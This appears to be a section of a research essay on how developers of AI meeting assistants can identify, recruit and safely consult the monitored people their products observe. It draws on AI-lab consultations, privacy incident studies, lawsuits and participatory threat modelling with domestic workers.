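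At least one of these conversations had a practical result. Scholars of character formation told Anthropic that people often rely on a mentor when they feel pressure to act against their values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that returns a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and saw much less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests. It hasn't yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool. In Ulrich's terms, the scholars took part as sources of knowledge about moral character, and nobody had asked them to act as witnesses for the people Claude affects.

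Anthropic's largest consultation was with users. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people with Claude accounts in December 2025. Claude then classified their answers, and 13.1% of the people (roughly 10,000) had raised surveillance or privacy. Users are clearly aware that AI can be used for spying, even without hearing from bystanders. But the category covers everything from authoritarian governments to the profiling of consumers, so we can infer little from the figure about any particular product.

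One interview shows what a user's account can leave out. A healthcare worker in the United States said that AI had taken over so much documentation that they had more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. The worker may well be right, but only the nurses and families could say whether they noticed the difference or minded an AI handling the notes. Anthropic warns that the interviewees were active users who already found Claude worthwhile, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. Anthropic had tested the interviewing tool on 1,250 professionals, 1,000 of them from the general workforce.

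For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, partly by hand and partly with another automated procedure. It adopted some of them and postponed or rejected others, but did not take the final proposals back to the participants. OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

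Consultation changed a document in this case, which most of the practitioners surveyed by Kallina and colleagues probably could not say of their own consultations. But OpenAI chose the prompts in advance, and it acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. Participants compared answers that a model might give to a user, so they had little opportunity to bring up people who appear in a recording but never type a prompt.

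Laboratories also consult outside testers and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can listen and speak, describes more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries. They examined, among other things, whether the model could identify people and how it perceived emotions, both of which would matter to a client on a recorded call. OpenAI brought them in as experts, so a developer can evidently identify some risks to bystanders without consulting any.

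| Exercise | Who and how many | About what | Asked as people the product observes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open call, July 2026 | Anyone who writes in; dozens of earlier focus groups | Questions about AI and society | No, though they could raise it |
| Anthropic, Public Record, published June 2026 | 51,993 Americans, including non-users | Hopes, fears, regulation and AI at work | No, as members of the public |
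| Anthropic, dialogues, reported May 2026 | People from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | How good character forms | No, as experts |
| Anthropic, interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Hopes and worries about AI | No, as users |
| Anthropic, test of the interviewing tool | 1,250 professionals | AI in their work | No, as professionals |
| OpenAI, rankings, August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers a model should give | No, as judges of the answers |
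| OpenAI, earlier pilots | About 1,000 people | How models behave | No, as reviewers |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o testers, 2024 | More than 100 outside testers | Risks of a model that listens and speaks | No, as experts |

The last column covers only what two companies have chosen to publish. A product team might have interviewed employees about their recorded meetings without publishing the results, and a business that deploys Claude might have consulted its own staff. The companies also had other aims, and it would be unfair to fault a survey about the future of AI for not finding the hazards of a meeting assistant.

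The difference between asking people for their views on AI and asking what has happened to them also matters in Dai's *Who is the public?* (2026). Dai assumes that the public has important things to say about its experiences with AI, but that decision makers don't usually listen. Dai proposes turning these experiences into evaluations, which can influence decisions. This would suit monitored people better than an opinion poll, because an employee could report that the assistant credited her with somebody else's task even if she had no view on AI regulation.

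AI agents could also speak for people. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that each represent one person in a discussion of AI policy. The 746 participants preferred being represented this way to giving their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents might join discussions that depend on confidential information, which companies can't readily share with the public.

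The study measured satisfaction and fairness, but a process can do well on both without finding any new risks. Agents also had more influence when told to be wordier or less cooperative. An employee who worries about annoying her manager might well tell her agent to be brief and agreeable, and so have less influence than a colleague without that worry.

### Rules about people who are not principals

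The laboratories have also written rules about how their models should treat people whose instructions the models don't follow. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from three kinds of principal and should treat instructions from anyone else as information. If a client on a call tells the assistant to forget a remark, the request shows what the client wants, but the assistant doesn't have to obey it. Claude should still care about such people's wellbeing. When it negotiates for one side, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

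OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within those limits. The spec addresses people outside this chain mainly through two of the other values, minimising harm and care. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

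Both documents therefore give a bystander some protection but no authority. This is sensible for many purposes, since an assistant that obeyed everyone in a meeting would be useless and easy to hijack. The protection also covers people no researcher will ever interview. For example, if a sales manager asks the assistant to guess from a client's voice how desperate the client is for a deal, a rule about caring for others might lead it to refuse.

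But a rule like this can only guide how the model uses the information it has. If the assistant wrongly records that an employee accepted a task, the rule won't help unless the model detects the error. Other hazards lie outside the model. The company's software controls whether recording continues after the client hangs up, and the manager decides how long to keep the files, so even a perfectly considerate model would not reduce either hazard.

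The developer also decides what counts as treating someone well. A developer might think it considerate to leave a client's nervous joke out of the minutes, while the client might care far more about who can replay the recording. Asking the client could reveal this, though the developer would still decide what to do.

A rule also gives little help when the interests of a principal and a bystander conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A meeting assistant would face many difficult cases. For instance, a manager may want a complete record of a disagreement, while the employee who lost the argument would prefer a summary that gives only the decision.

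Consulting monitored employees and clients could help developers find test cases they might otherwise miss. OpenAI already describes collective alignment as one way for the public to shape how its models behave, and Anthropic hopes that its conversations will inform which behaviours it evaluates. Neither company would have to change its chain of command to ask these people for examples. An engineer can easily write a test in which a manager tells the assistant to insult a client, but it may take someone who has sat through a recorded appraisal to suggest one in which every instruction is polite and an employee still loses her bonus because of the assistant's summary.

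## Listing the people an assistant observes

Before a developer can consult monitored people, it has to work out who they are. For the meeting assistant, they include everyone on the call and people who never join it, such as a colleague on sick leave whose unfinished work the others discuss.

The quickest way to make a list is to brainstorm. In *Identify Indirect Stakeholders*, Teeters (2022) gives research and design teams a one-hour exercise in which they name two or three kinds of people a project affects without involving them directly, then list each group's concerns and benefits. In Teeters's example, a team planning a programme on healthy growth for children under five changed how it presented the programme because it considered older siblings, who would hear the same advice at home.

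The exercise takes only an hour and covers benefits as well as concerns, but the result depends on what the participants happen to think of. A team that makes meeting software would probably name the client, and could easily fill its two or three places before it thought of the colleague on sick leave. The team could ask a language model for more names, but it would still be guessing. Tracing the assistant's data takes longer but relies less on imagination.

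### Following the data

Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, traced data in this way to study 257 past privacy incidents. They took the incidents from 2024 news coverage in the United States, Britain and Australia, and left out data breaches because they wanted cases where the technology had worked as intended. For each incident, they recorded whom the data was about, who first shared it, who received it, who handled it afterwards and who used it to cause harm. In one case, an app that gave motorists feedback on their driving sent the data to a broker. The broker sold it to an insurance company, which raised the premiums of drivers it considered aggressive.

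Some of these chains had as many as six transfers between the person and the harm. When somebody had shared data voluntarily, Veitch and colleagues never found the privacy violation at that first step. This is nearly true by definition, because they define a violation as a loss of control over personal information. Still, developers who trace the recording only as far as their own servers would miss most of what can go wrong.

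A developer can do the same thing before release, in four steps:

1. Trace what the assistant takes in, infers, stores and passes on.
2. At each point, name everyone whose speech, image, work or behaviour is present.
3. Record whether each of them chose the system, can change it, can see its output, benefits from it and can leave.
4. Decide whom to consult first.

It helps to trace one real meeting through one customer's settings, because one company can keep recordings for a week while another with the same assistant keeps them for ten years. The trace should run from whatever makes the assistant start recording until somebody deletes the last copy. Much of the information is in documents the developer already has, such as its supplier contracts and privacy policy.

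Suppose the company also has a few agency workers, whom the assistant covers in its performance notes, and that the manager sends their notes on to the agency. The first two steps might then produce this:

| Point | What happens | Who is present |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Sound, video, typed chat and the list of invitees | Everyone on the call, people they mention, and anyone within range of a microphone |
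| Infers | Who is speaking, who agreed to do what, and how well each worker is doing | Employees, agency workers, the client, and absent colleagues who are given tasks |
| Stores | Recordings, transcripts, summaries and performance notes | The same people, including those who have since left the company |
| Passes on | Summaries to invitees, notes to the manager and the agency, and recordings to suppliers | Anyone in those files |

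The second row is easy to leave out because nobody says these things aloud in the meeting. An assistant may analyse people's voices to work out who is speaking. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, reports that privacy advocates worry about companies creating voiceprints without consent. A voiceprint identifies a person, somewhat like a fingerprint, and can give access to things like bank accounts. Bussewitz also reports that some technology companies resell data from their note-taking tools or train AI models on confidential transcripts, so the last row needs particular care.

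### Who can do what about it

The third step turns the names into a table. The manager is there for comparison:

| Person | Chose it? | Can change it? | Sees the output? | Benefits? | Can leave? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Partly, with the employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in meetings she runs | Separately, as a primary user |
| Agency worker | No | No | No | A little | Only by giving up the job | 1 |
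| Employee | No | No | Summaries, and notes once signed | Somewhat | Only by missing meetings or resigning | 2 |
| Colleague discussed while absent | No | No | The same, if she looks | A little | No | 2, with other employees |
| Client | No | No | Only if someone forwards it | A little | Yes, but it may cost the contract | 3 |
| Housemate overheard at home | No | No | No | No | Only by keeping out of earshot | 4 |

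A yes or no in the "can leave" column would omit important differences between people's situations. Veitch and colleagues had a similar problem with consent and sorted it into five kinds: the person does not know about the data collection, has no way to refuse, has to agree to get a service, agrees under pressure, or agrees freely. The client who stays on the line because the contract matters is under pressure, while the housemate probably doesn't know about the recording.

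The order in the last column depends mainly on what decisions people make using the assistant's output and whether the person observed can catch a mistake before those decisions are made, rather than on the number of noes. The housemate has more noes than the employee, but nobody is likely to decide anything about the housemate because of a few words in the background.

The running example shows how much the second one matters. Only 0.12 of the assistant's 1.2 errors a quarter reached the employee's appraisal, because she or a colleague caught the rest. If the agency worker attends as many meetings but never receives the summaries, and nobody else checks the parts about her, all 1.2 errors go uncorrected, ten times as many as for the employee. These errors may also affect where the agency sends her next.

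A good objection to this order is that the people with the least access to an assistant may also have the least to say about it. The agency worker can't describe the errors in notes she has never seen, so a developer who can afford only five interviews might learn more from employees who have read the notes about them. But the agency worker can react to sample notes about an invented worker, and she knows things the employees don't, such as what the agency does with a bad reference. A developer with that budget could reasonably interview two or three people from each of the first two rows rather than five from either.

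### People the list tends to miss

People who appear only in stored data are the easiest to overlook, since they may never have been near the assistant. A hospital in Ontario, Canada, discovered this when an AI transcription tool, Otter.ai, recorded what was said at a meeting of its liver specialists. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients*, a physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to his calendar.

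The tool joined the next meeting without him. Scassa writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the tool then emailed a summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation. Both documents contained sensitive health information about seven patients. None of the patients had chosen the tool, and they could not have changed its settings or left the meeting.

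Otter.ai's developer could have found the problem by asking what makes the tool start recording. A calendar entry triggered it, whether or not the user was at the meeting or should still have been invited. The hospital would not have found the problem by tracing the software it had bought, because the tool belonged to someone who no longer worked there.

Veitch and colleagues found other cases in which a company or government already held data that led to a person who had never shared any. In one, somebody's DNA upload to an ancestry service led to the prosecution of a relative. For the meeting assistant, the equivalent is a former employee whose name is still in last year's transcripts.

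Developers who list people by when a product is meant to be used can also miss people it observes at other times. A smart camera may film a nanny eating lunch or phoning her sister, and the meeting assistant may still be recording after the client hangs up. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports on a user who alleges that Meta's AI glasses recorded several of his conversations even though he had not said the words that are supposed to activate them. If he is right, the glasses also recorded the people he was talking to when even he thought the glasses were off.

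Intermediaries are harder to classify, because the assistant may not observe them at all. An agency that supplies nannies or office workers might agree to monitoring on the workers' behalf, with or without telling them, and later receive reports on them. The agency belongs on the list because of this control, and because a worker may worry about displeasing the agency rather than the household or company.

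A person dealing with a business can also be dealing with its technical supplier without knowing it. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three lawsuits. In one, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman says she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She alleges that it transcribed the call, collected her name and card details, kept the information to improve SoundHound's AI models and shared call data with outside contractors. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but argues that it did not disclose that a separate AI company would use the call for its own purposes. Her complaint quotes SoundHound's own privacy policy, so anyone who looked could have found at least part of the route her data took.

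Finally, people can become targets when somebody puts old data to a new use. Veitch and colleagues give the example of the University of Melbourne, which used location data from its Wi-Fi network as evidence in misconduct proceedings against students who had attended pro-Palestinian protests. A list of the people the network affected might have included those students from the start, but only as internet users. Each entry needs a date and a purpose, so that the developer knows to revisit it when, for example, a customer switches on the performance notes.

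Training an AI model on recordings is another new use, and the people in the recordings may have no way to refuse. The plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola* alleges that Granola, a note-taking tool, records meetings from its user's microphone and speakers, so no visible bot joins the call. The plaintiff also alleges that Granola offers ways to notify the other participants but leaves them off by default. On some plans, it allegedly also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default. The customer can opt out of this, but people without a Granola account can't. The "can change it" column should record this difference.

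### Checking the list against incident records

A developer can then compare the list with harms that have already happened. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three of these databases and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. But the main analyses group the people harmed in different ways, and their findings about who suffers most seem at first to conflict.

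Li and colleagues found that an "overwhelming majority" of their 499 incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the AI. They recorded malicious use 198 times, or in about 40% of the incidents. In many of these cases, people used deepfakes to impersonate executives, run scams or make sexual images of others without their knowledge. The deepfakes harmed people who never used the AI, but nobody was using it to observe them at work or at home.

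Even if all 198 malicious incidents harmed outsiders, most of the other 301 would still have harmed outsiders as long as at least 70% of the original 499 did. The phrase "overwhelming majority" suggests that they did. But the remaining incidents are not mainly about monitoring either. Problematic data collection came up 86 times, and the privacy cases in that group mostly concerned developers who gathered training data by, for example, copying it from the internet.

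Two of the coding rules may also have affected the totals. When an incident caused more than two kinds of harm, Li and colleagues kept only the two most severe. They judged severity partly by the size of the group affected, which would tend to favour harm to society over harm to one user. When a report was unclear about whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst case.

The earlier study of 639 incidents found the opposite, that mostly direct users were harmed. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, since the earlier study was not limited to generative AI. They also point to a separate study of 35 incidents with AI speech generators, in which most harms fell on people who had not used them, as in their own study. This explanation is plausible, since a voice-cloning tool is much better suited to fooling strangers than to hurting its owner. But the earlier study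 also used language models to classify the reports, while Li and colleagues read theirs by hand, so the technology may not explain all of the difference.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) finds a more even split across 962 incidents of all kinds. The public suffered harm in 39% of them, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. One incident can count in several groups, so the figures don't show that outsiders suffer more often than users. The figures also depend on which incidents reach the database. At least 41 were Tesla crashes, in which the driver is normally a user, and 44 were scams, nearly all involving deepfakes.

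The word "public" here covers people harmed during ordinary activities that they can't opt out of, such as walking down the street or visiting a hospital, and it includes victims of scams. Richards and colleagues have separate categories for employees harmed while doing their jobs and for "participants", who come into contact with an AI system because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job. The employee on the recorded call would belong in the first category and the client probably in the second, so we can learn little about either of them from the 39%.

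The same four researchers who studied the 639 incidents have since examined 1,256 from one database. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), they classify 286 of these (22.7%) as having happened at work. They focused on AI that performs work tasks, and they surveyed people who know those tasks well about what the AI should be like. For performance notes, that would mean asking the managers who write appraisals rather than the employees the appraisals describe.

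The databases contain some clear cases of monitoring. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. In Chicago, the authorities held an innocent man for nearly a year, partly because of ShotSpotter evidence, before prosecutors dropped the case. The count of seven means little, though, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

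The bigger difficulty is that somebody outside the company usually has to notice a harm before it can enter a database. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 of their incidents against companies' filings with the American securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). Companies write these filings for investors, so the low figure is not surprising, but it means that most of what we know comes from journalists, courts and victims. An employee who loses a bonus because of a mistake in her notes may never find out that an assistant drafted them, and newspapers rarely cover one person's appraisal.

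In the Ontario case, the tool sent its summary to 65 people, and the hospital reported the breach under the province's health privacy law, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). If the tool had emailed the summary only to the departed physician, the hospital might still not know about the breach.

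Lawsuits have a similar bias. People can only sue over a recording they know about, and a court may want evidence of how it affected them. In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs objected to Google turning on Gemini features by default in its email, chat and meeting products. Bleicher and Landis report that a judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed or explained how it had harmed them. They also couldn't ask for an injunction, because they could turn the features off themselves. They have since amended the complaint. Someone who only writes to a Gmail user can't turn the features off, and would probably find it even harder to learn what Gemini had read.

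A developer can therefore add people to the list because of an incident, but should not remove anyone because no incident has been found. The Ontario breach justifies a row for people who are discussed in their absence, although it doesn't show how often this happens. If a search finds no incident involving agency workers' performance notes, the developer can't tell whether the notes are accurate or the workers never see them.

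## Recruiting and questioning people who are monitored

A developer can use a list of the people an assistant observes to decide which roles to recruit from, but it then has to find people in those roles who are willing to talk. Those with the most to report may also face the greatest risk if they do. For example, the developer needs to hear from an employee who lost her bonus because of a mistake in her performance notes. But she depends on the manager who signed those notes and will sign the next ones, and the manager's company is the developer's customer.

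The developer cannot remove that dependence by changing how it runs a consultation, but it can decide who invites the monitored person, who else is in the room and who reads her answers. These decisions affect how much she can safely say.

### Finding people to ask

The quickest way for a developer to recruit monitored workers is through their employer, the developer's customer. The customer knows which teams use the assistant, can release staff during paid hours and can confirm whether the performance notes are switched on. But the customer also learns who took part, and a manager who chooses the participants may choose those least likely to complain. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), written by a nonprofit for companies new to consulting the public, warns that employees may hold back criticism because they worry about their jobs. The warning concerns the developer's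 own staff, but the customer's staff have the same reason to be careful. If a developer has no other way to reach these workers, it can ask the customer to invite everyone the assistant records, and have people reply to the developer directly.

A developer can recruit people independently, through advertisements or a research panel, without the employer knowing. It is then harder to confirm that this particular assistant records someone's meetings, and the advertisement affects who answers it. Słupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Threat Modelling*, recruited for eight workshops on online safety with fliers, newsletters and social media posts that said no expertise was needed. The roughly 90 people who came tended to be well educated and already fairly comfortable with technology. An advertisement about "attitudes to AI" would probably attract people who are interested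 in AI, so it would be better to ask "Does software record your meetings at work?", which describes the people the developer wants.

A developer could also approach a union or an advocacy group. Partnership on AI points out that one person's experience is hard to generalise from. Union staff may see patterns across their members, and a union official can report a complaint without naming the member who made it. But a union may refuse because it sees a technology company as an opponent in negotiations or fears damaging its reputation with members. Consultants who recruit for a fee are easier to hire, though a developer can't easily judge how good their relationships with the affected people are.

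Representatives also have their own priorities, as the newspaper typists found, and clients on a call usually have no representative. For the meeting assistant, the developer could sensibly ask a union to pass on the invitation, then interview employees individually and ask the union official separately about patterns. The developer would have to find clients through a panel or a trade association, because a sales team is unlikely to volunteer its customers for an interview about being recorded.

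Managers and employees should meet the developer separately, because an employee may not want to contradict a manager who is in the room. A joint session helps to settle facts, for example when a manager says she deletes recordings after a month but an employee has seen one from last year. The developer can get most of that benefit by asking several managers later whether they ever keep recordings longer than planned.

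Whether to question monitored people together is less clear. In one of the eight workshops on online safety, all the participants had had intimate images of themselves shared without their consent, and one said the others were only the third and fourth victims they had ever spoken to. In *Safer (Cyber)Spaces*, a doctoral thesis covering these and later workshops, Słupska (2022) reports that grouping people with similar experiences produced more specific answers. But colleagues can repeat what they hear, so groups are safer when their members come from different companies, and employees of the same company are better interviewed alone.

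### Protecting the people who take part

*They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You* (Słupska, Cho and colleagues, 2022), a study of migrant domestic workers in Britain, gives the fullest example of how to protect participants. The researchers made no audio or video recordings, took notes by hand without names, and let people answer anonymously on an online platform. Some workers joined from a park so that their employers could not overhear them.

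A developer of meeting software should take the same care, and should not let its own assistant take the minutes. It should also keep the session out of people's work calendars. In the Ontario hospital case, a calendar entry was enough to bring a transcription tool into a meeting, and an employee's company assistant could join her interview the same way.

Removing names does not always keep an employee anonymous. In a team of six, everyone knows who was on sick leave in March, so an account that mentions the leave can identify her. The developer can combine answers from several companies, and can show an employee the planned description of her story before anyone else reads it.

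Partnership on AI treats all participation as labour that companies should recognise. Słupska and colleagues paid each participant £50. Interviewers should pay employees directly, because a payment through the employer would reveal who took part. They should also pay those who stop early, so that nobody feels obliged to answer a difficult question. Go-betweens should be paid too. In the domestic worker study, the peer researcher was Marissa Begonia of the support group Voice of Domestic Workers. The grant covered her time in workshops, but not the time she spent setting them up or commenting on the paper. Słupska wanted more of her advice but was reluctant to ask for more unpaid work.

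When a company leads a consultation, it usually keeps control of the information and can use it as it likes, according to Partnership on AI. With the meeting assistant, the customer may also feel entitled to know what its staff said. Before recruiting anyone, the developer should settle in writing who can see the answers and how they may be used. The customer could receive a summary covering several companies, with no transcripts and no list of who attended.

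Partnership on AI also suggests asking whether people can later withdraw what they said, whether they can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and whether a policy protects them from retaliation. The agreement matters because it could stop an employee from telling her union what she learned about the assistant. A promise of no retaliation is harder to keep because the developer has little power inside another company, so she is safer if her employer never finds out that she took part.

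### How participatory threat modelling works

Engineers usually begin a threat model with the product. *Security Through Care* (Słupska, 2021) adapts four standard questions to domestic abuse: what are you building, what can go wrong, what can we do about it, and did you do a decent job of analysis? These questions help a developer notice that an abuser could use a feature such as location tracking, but they are less likely to uncover a threat that doesn't involve the product's features.

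Participatory threat modelling begins by asking the people at risk what they fear, whatever technology is involved. In the eight workshops on online safety, the organisers asked participants what they wanted to protect online, what made them feel threatened and what they wanted to improve. Volunteers then helped participants change their settings, and everyone discussed cybersecurity in general. Many participants didn't have enough time to both identify threats and act on them.

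Słupska and colleagues sorted their questions for domestic workers into three groups. The first covered what the workers used and most wanted to protect, and what "being safe" meant to them. The second covered threats, including whether they had ever worked in a house with a camera and how they had found out. The third covered what advice the workers would give each other, what support they needed and what they wanted to ask.

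To turn such answers into a list of hazards, a developer also needs to know how each threat could reach the person and what harm would follow. With the meeting assistant, the five resulting steps might go like this:

| Question | An employee might answer | A client might answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do you want to protect? | My reputation for finishing what I take on | The highest price I would pay |
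| From whom? | My manager | The sales team |
| How could they get at it? | The assistant gives me a colleague's task and nobody checks the summary | It keeps recording while I talk to my own colleague after the sales team leaves |
| What would happen then? | A poor appraisal and no bonus | They would stop offering discounts |
| What do you already do about it? | I email my manager my own list of tasks | I phone my colleague separately |

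The third answer gives the developer something to investigate. Without it, the employee's concern is only "my manager might think badly of me", which people in most jobs could say. The last answer can change the developer's risk estimate, because the employee's emails may be the only reason that errors rarely reach her appraisal. It is also the answer most likely to be used against her, much as management used the Örebro repair workers' descriptions of their jobs to time them. The developer should record that employees check the summaries themselves, but not which employees.

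In *Hey Siri, Find My Ex*, a training talk on domestic abuse, Galperin (2025) also asks how likely people are to need the protection and how bad the consequences would be if it failed. These questions are good and plainly worded, but they are for estimating risk. If the facilitator asks them too early, people may leave out hazards they think are unlikely.

### What the domestic workers said

The 2022 study involved 32 migrant domestic workers, mostly cleaners and nannies, in five workshops. Voice of Domestic Workers, which is run by and for such workers, had noticed that its members were increasingly worried about digital privacy. Begonia helped write the questions, organise the workshops and lead the discussions. The researchers collected answers in the first four workshops. In the fifth, they presented their early analysis, which grouped the threats into three categories, and asked participants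 to rank them.

Słupska and colleagues found that monitoring by employers came third, behind government surveillance and behind online scams and harassment. They had expected it to come first, since the workers dealt with it every day.

The workers feared that the health service, or the agency that checks criminal records, might pass their details to the Home Office, which handles immigration. All of them had the right to remain in Britain, but some lived with people who did not. One had hesitated to take a Covid test for fear that someone would come to the house to investigate. Others described identity theft, fake romances and a man who advertised for a cleaner and then asked the applicant to also be his girlfriend.

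The workers disagreed about cameras. Twenty had worked in a home with CCTV or a similar device, and seven said they had not. Słupska counts 12 who said cameras made them feel uncomfortable, nervous or scared, and seven who thought footage could protect them from a false accusation. One worker said a camera could provide evidence if an employer slapped her. Another had been caught on camera while trying to escape an abusive job, and called it "a trap, a cage". A third could see the cameras' pictures on her own phone, which made her trust her employer much more.

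If the researchers had asked only about cameras, they would have heard plenty about them and could easily have concluded that cameras were the workers' greatest fear. Słupska writes that a threat model limited to smart home devices could never have included the Home Office's access to medical records.

Threats from immigration policy and from surveillance are connected, even if a camera manufacturer can do nothing about the policy. Słupska notes that a worker with secure immigration status can more easily confront her employer about surveillance. A manufacturer that relies on workers to object to a badly placed camera is therefore relying on something that many of them can't safely do. Similarly, an employee whose visa depends on her job has more to lose from a wrong performance note than a colleague who could find another job.

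The ranking should be treated with some caution because the researchers drew up the categories and the workers belonged to an organisation that campaigns for better visa rights. Słupska compares them with migrants in an American study, whose understanding of government surveillance was vague and resigned, and suggests that the group's political character may explain the difference. Workers recruited through a nanny agency might have ranked a different fear first.

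The study covered cameras, phones and social media rather than AI assistants. It had no comparison group of employers, so it can't show which of these threats an employer would have missed. A later study, *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers about AI-driven devices.

The researchers gave the workers something in return by turning their questions and advice into a free guide, Słupska and Begonia's *Digital Privacy & Security Guide*. In her thesis, Słupska worries that such guides can give already vulnerable people the extra work of protecting themselves. A developer that responded to its interviews with a page of tips for employees would deserve the same criticism, especially if it could have changed the setting that made the tips necessary.

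### Questioning people who don't know what the system can do

One domestic worker asked her employers about a gadget in the laundry room, and they told her it was for music. She also said that her employer could hear her everywhere. People like her can describe how they live with a device but may have no way to find out what it records. An employee who has never seen the performance notes an AI assistant drafted about her is in a similar position.

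Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested which AI failures people could name without prompting. They surveyed 960 Americans online and gave each person one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. About half read only about an ordinary use, such as asking Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. The others also read about the failure, here a recipe that included a cereal containing nuts, and rated how likely it was. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

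Of the answers from people who had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned false or made-up information. Very few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, even though both are common in reports of real incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they see directly in what the chatbot writes.

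If monitored people are similar to the study's participants, employees will probably tell a developer about wrong names in a summary, but are less likely to mention that the company keeps recordings for ten years or that a supplier trains its models on them. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because 93% of participants used generative AI and most scenarios asked them to imagine being the user. Li and colleagues think this framing may have discouraged participants from imagining misuse. One of the few scenarios without it described a student whose teacher uses Waso to comment on poems and sends the comments without reading them. The small group of participants who did not use AI mentioned data collection more often, so a client who has never used the assistant might too.

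Concrete situations also seemed to help. When people explained their general opinion of AI's impact, 42.9% of the answers were entirely positive, and the rest mostly mentioned broad problems such as lost jobs, environmental damage and a decline in creativity. When given a scenario, people described injuries, financial losses, legal trouble and many other consequences. The consequences they named depended more on the situation than on whether they had read about the failure. The nut allergy scenario made people think of injury, while the one about writing a trivia quiz made them think of false beliefs.

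This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the scenarios. People who got the general question were asked to explain an opinion, while those who got a scenario were asked directly for a bad consequence. Each person also saw only one scenario, so the wider range of risks comes from combining answers about 24 situations, and individuals did not necessarily think of more risks. The comparison is still a good reason to ask an employee about her last recorded meeting before asking what she thinks of AI.

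The facilitator should explain in ordinary words what the assistant does, including what it infers, with statements such as "It guesses who is speaking, and sometimes it guesses wrong." The explanation should cover which settings the employer controls and avoid both "secure" and "surveillance", since either word suggests what people should think. Promises can also distort answers. The staff in *AutoMeet* who accepted having their meetings recorded had just read that the recordings would be deleted. Showing people a sample summary and some performance notes about an invented worker also helps, because most people find it easier to criticise a concrete example than a description.

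Any description gives people ideas, so the open questions have to come first. The facilitator should then label each hazard by when it came up:

| Label | When the person raised it | What it can tell the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Before hearing what the assistant does | What people already notice or fear; may add a hazard |
| After description | After hearing it or seeing a sample | What they can work out once they know; may add a hazard |
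| Endorsed | When shown the developer's own list | Whether they agree; may change the ranking |

Suppose 11 of 12 employees tick "keeps recording after the client hangs up" on the developer's list, but only one had mentioned it before seeing the list. The developer can report that nearly all of them recognise the hazard, but not that they found it, because it was already on the list.

The notes should also include the questions participants ask. One domestic worker asked whether it was legal to record workers in the home. When the researchers tried to answer, they found that British law on the subject was complex and ambiguous. If several employees ask who can read their performance notes, that reveals a problem even if none of them has had a bad experience.

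### A session for the meeting assistant

The following plan is for a 90-minute online meeting of four to six employees from different companies, each joining from a place they have chosen. A facilitator who does not work for the developer would be better than the engineer who built the performance notes, who may find it hard not to defend them.

1. Ground rules (10 minutes). "We work for the company that makes the assistant. We aren't recording this. Your employers won't see your answers or know that you came. You can skip any question, or leave, and we'll still pay you. We can't promise to change anything, but by the end of next month we'll tell you what the company decided."
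2. Open questions (15 minutes). "Think of the last meeting you had that was recorded. What happened, from the invitation until after it ended? Did anything about it bother you? Is there anything else at work that worries you more?" People type their answers anonymously before anyone speaks, and nobody sees the others' answers until everyone has finished.
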